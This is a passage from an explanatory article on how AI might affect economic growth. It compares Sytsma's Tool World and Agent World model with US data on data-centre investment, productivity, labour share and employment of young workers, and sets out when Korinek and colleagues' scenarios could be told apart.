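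The model's conclusion is partly built into its assumptions. Economic growth in Tool World depends on the number of human researchers, which can grow only as fast as the population, and Agent World removes that limit by definition. The size of the effect is therefore more informative than its direction. Growth in Agent World averages 4–6% a year, close to Moll and Imas's baseline, even though AI can do every job. It exceeds growth in Tool World by 25 percentage points or more only when AI agents make up at least 90% of researchers. The difference also depends heavily on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much the economy invests in computing. In about 2% of simulations, where agents are inefficient and computing is scarce, Tool World grows faster.

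Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and the transition costs nothing, so he treats the results as an upper bound on the benefits. He calculates that giving up Agent World until 2045 would be worthwhile only if Tool World brought other benefits, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP.

### What the American economy shows

American GDP is about $31 trillion a year. AI can add to it by prompting people to build data centres or by making workers and firms more productive, but only the productivity gains would be a lasting multiplier.

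Estimates of how much building AI data centres contributed to growth in 2025 range from nothing to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. The main dispute is about imports. Computer equipment makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from Asia. GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If companies spend an extra $200 billion on data centres and three quarters of that goes to imports, the spending directly adds $50 billion, or 0.16%, to American GDP. With no imports, it would add 0.65%. Economists at Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase have adjusted for imports in this way and estimate a contribution close to zero. Others think this adjustment is too narrow a measure of the boom's effects.

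Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If spending on data centres jumps by $200 billion and then stays at the new level, it raises growth in the first year but not in the second. If it later drops back, it lowers growth. The Korea Times expects the boost to be short-lived because AI will do little for productivity in large sectors such as care, construction and hospitality. It also warns that data centres could push up energy prices, and with them inflation and interest rates. Rising share prices may have supported the economy too, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, thinks this effect has been larger than that of building data centres, and is more fragile.

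The evidence on productivity is weaker still. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, contrasts this with a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of firms using their workers and machines more intensively. By that measure, productivity rose by only 0.2% over the year. During the computer boom around 2000, it grew by about 3% a year for several years. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* quotes the economist Torsten Slok's conclusion that the "productivity payoff from AI remains a forecast rather than an observation", but replies that free AI services may be worth a great deal to users without appearing in the figures.

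Slower workforce growth could also hide a gain in productivity. The American labour force grew by 0.7% a year from 2008 to 2025, but e15 reports that immigration restrictions are bringing this close to zero. If GDP keeps growing by 2% a year while the number of workers stays the same, output per worker must also grow by 2%, up from about 1.3%. That would not show that AI was the cause, however, since employers who are short of workers have reason to invest in all kinds of machinery.

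Workers' share of income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Brown. AI could have contributed, since every scenario in the Anthropic model shifts income from workers to owners of capital. But the share had been falling for decades before anyone used language models. The 53% figure also isn't comparable with the model's starting point of 60%, which is a conventional round number.

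The clearest sign of AI in the labour market is among young workers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment in this group 19% below that of its peers. AI may have taken over the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners, while experienced workers keep the work that requires judgement. But software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic, then became more cautious when interest rates rose. Firms cutting costs, whether or not they use AI, often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts the young most.

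Comparing young and older workers within the same firm would help rule out causes that affect the whole firm, such as its borrowing costs, but not a general preference for experienced staff in uncertain times. Stronger evidence of AI's effect would be a gap between the two groups that opens in each occupation soon after AI can do that occupation's basic tasks, and that stays open when interest rates fall.

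Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would barely show in national figures. If the young people in these jobs make up 1% of all workers, the 19% gap in the 2026 update equals about 0.2% of all jobs, and some of those affected will have found other work. Korinek and colleagues say the effects on the overall labour market have been muted so far. Their model starts from an unemployment rate of 3.8%, which rises by only 0.1 percentage points by 2030 in the modest scenario.

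### How soon would the figures tell the scenarios apart?

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. The TFP formula above implies that AI had raised American productivity by a total of 0.3–0.4% by then, which would be too small to see in official statistics. This effect is almost the same in all three scenarios because they start from the same measurements of what AI can do and how much people use it.

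The table shows a rough estimate, based on the published assumptions, of how many percentage points AI would add to TFP growth in each of the next three years. Without AI, TFP in the model grows by 1% a year.

| Year ending | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Mid-2028 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Mid-2029 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 6 |

An extra 1.1 points in the first year would double TFP growth, but economists could easily miss it. The two measures of productivity growth at the end of 2025 differed by 1.6 points, partly because one covers a quarter and the other a whole year. The extreme scenario should be hard to overlook by mid-2028. Telling the modest scenario from the substantial one would take until about 2029, and a recession could delay it further. Anton Korinek told Brown that the next year or two should show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity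 gains are growing. Those trends should give earlier warning than GDP.

In the extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would also win the bet nearly four years before the deadline. The 15.4% is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of almost 17%. After allowing for population growth, output per person would rise by about 16% in the year to January 2030, just enough to win. In the substantial scenario, the economy would grow by 5.4%, faster than the 4.7% in the best year of the dot-com boom, but Moll would still be well on course to win.

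These figures can't yet show how the economy would respond to early superintelligence, because today's AI does only a small share of the work. A single year of fast growth wouldn't be enough to show it later, either. If US growth reached 5% in 2029, the country might be at the peak of a one-time boost to output or in the early part of a continuing acceleration in growth. Economists could tell which only by watching whether AI kept taking over new kinds of work, including physical work.
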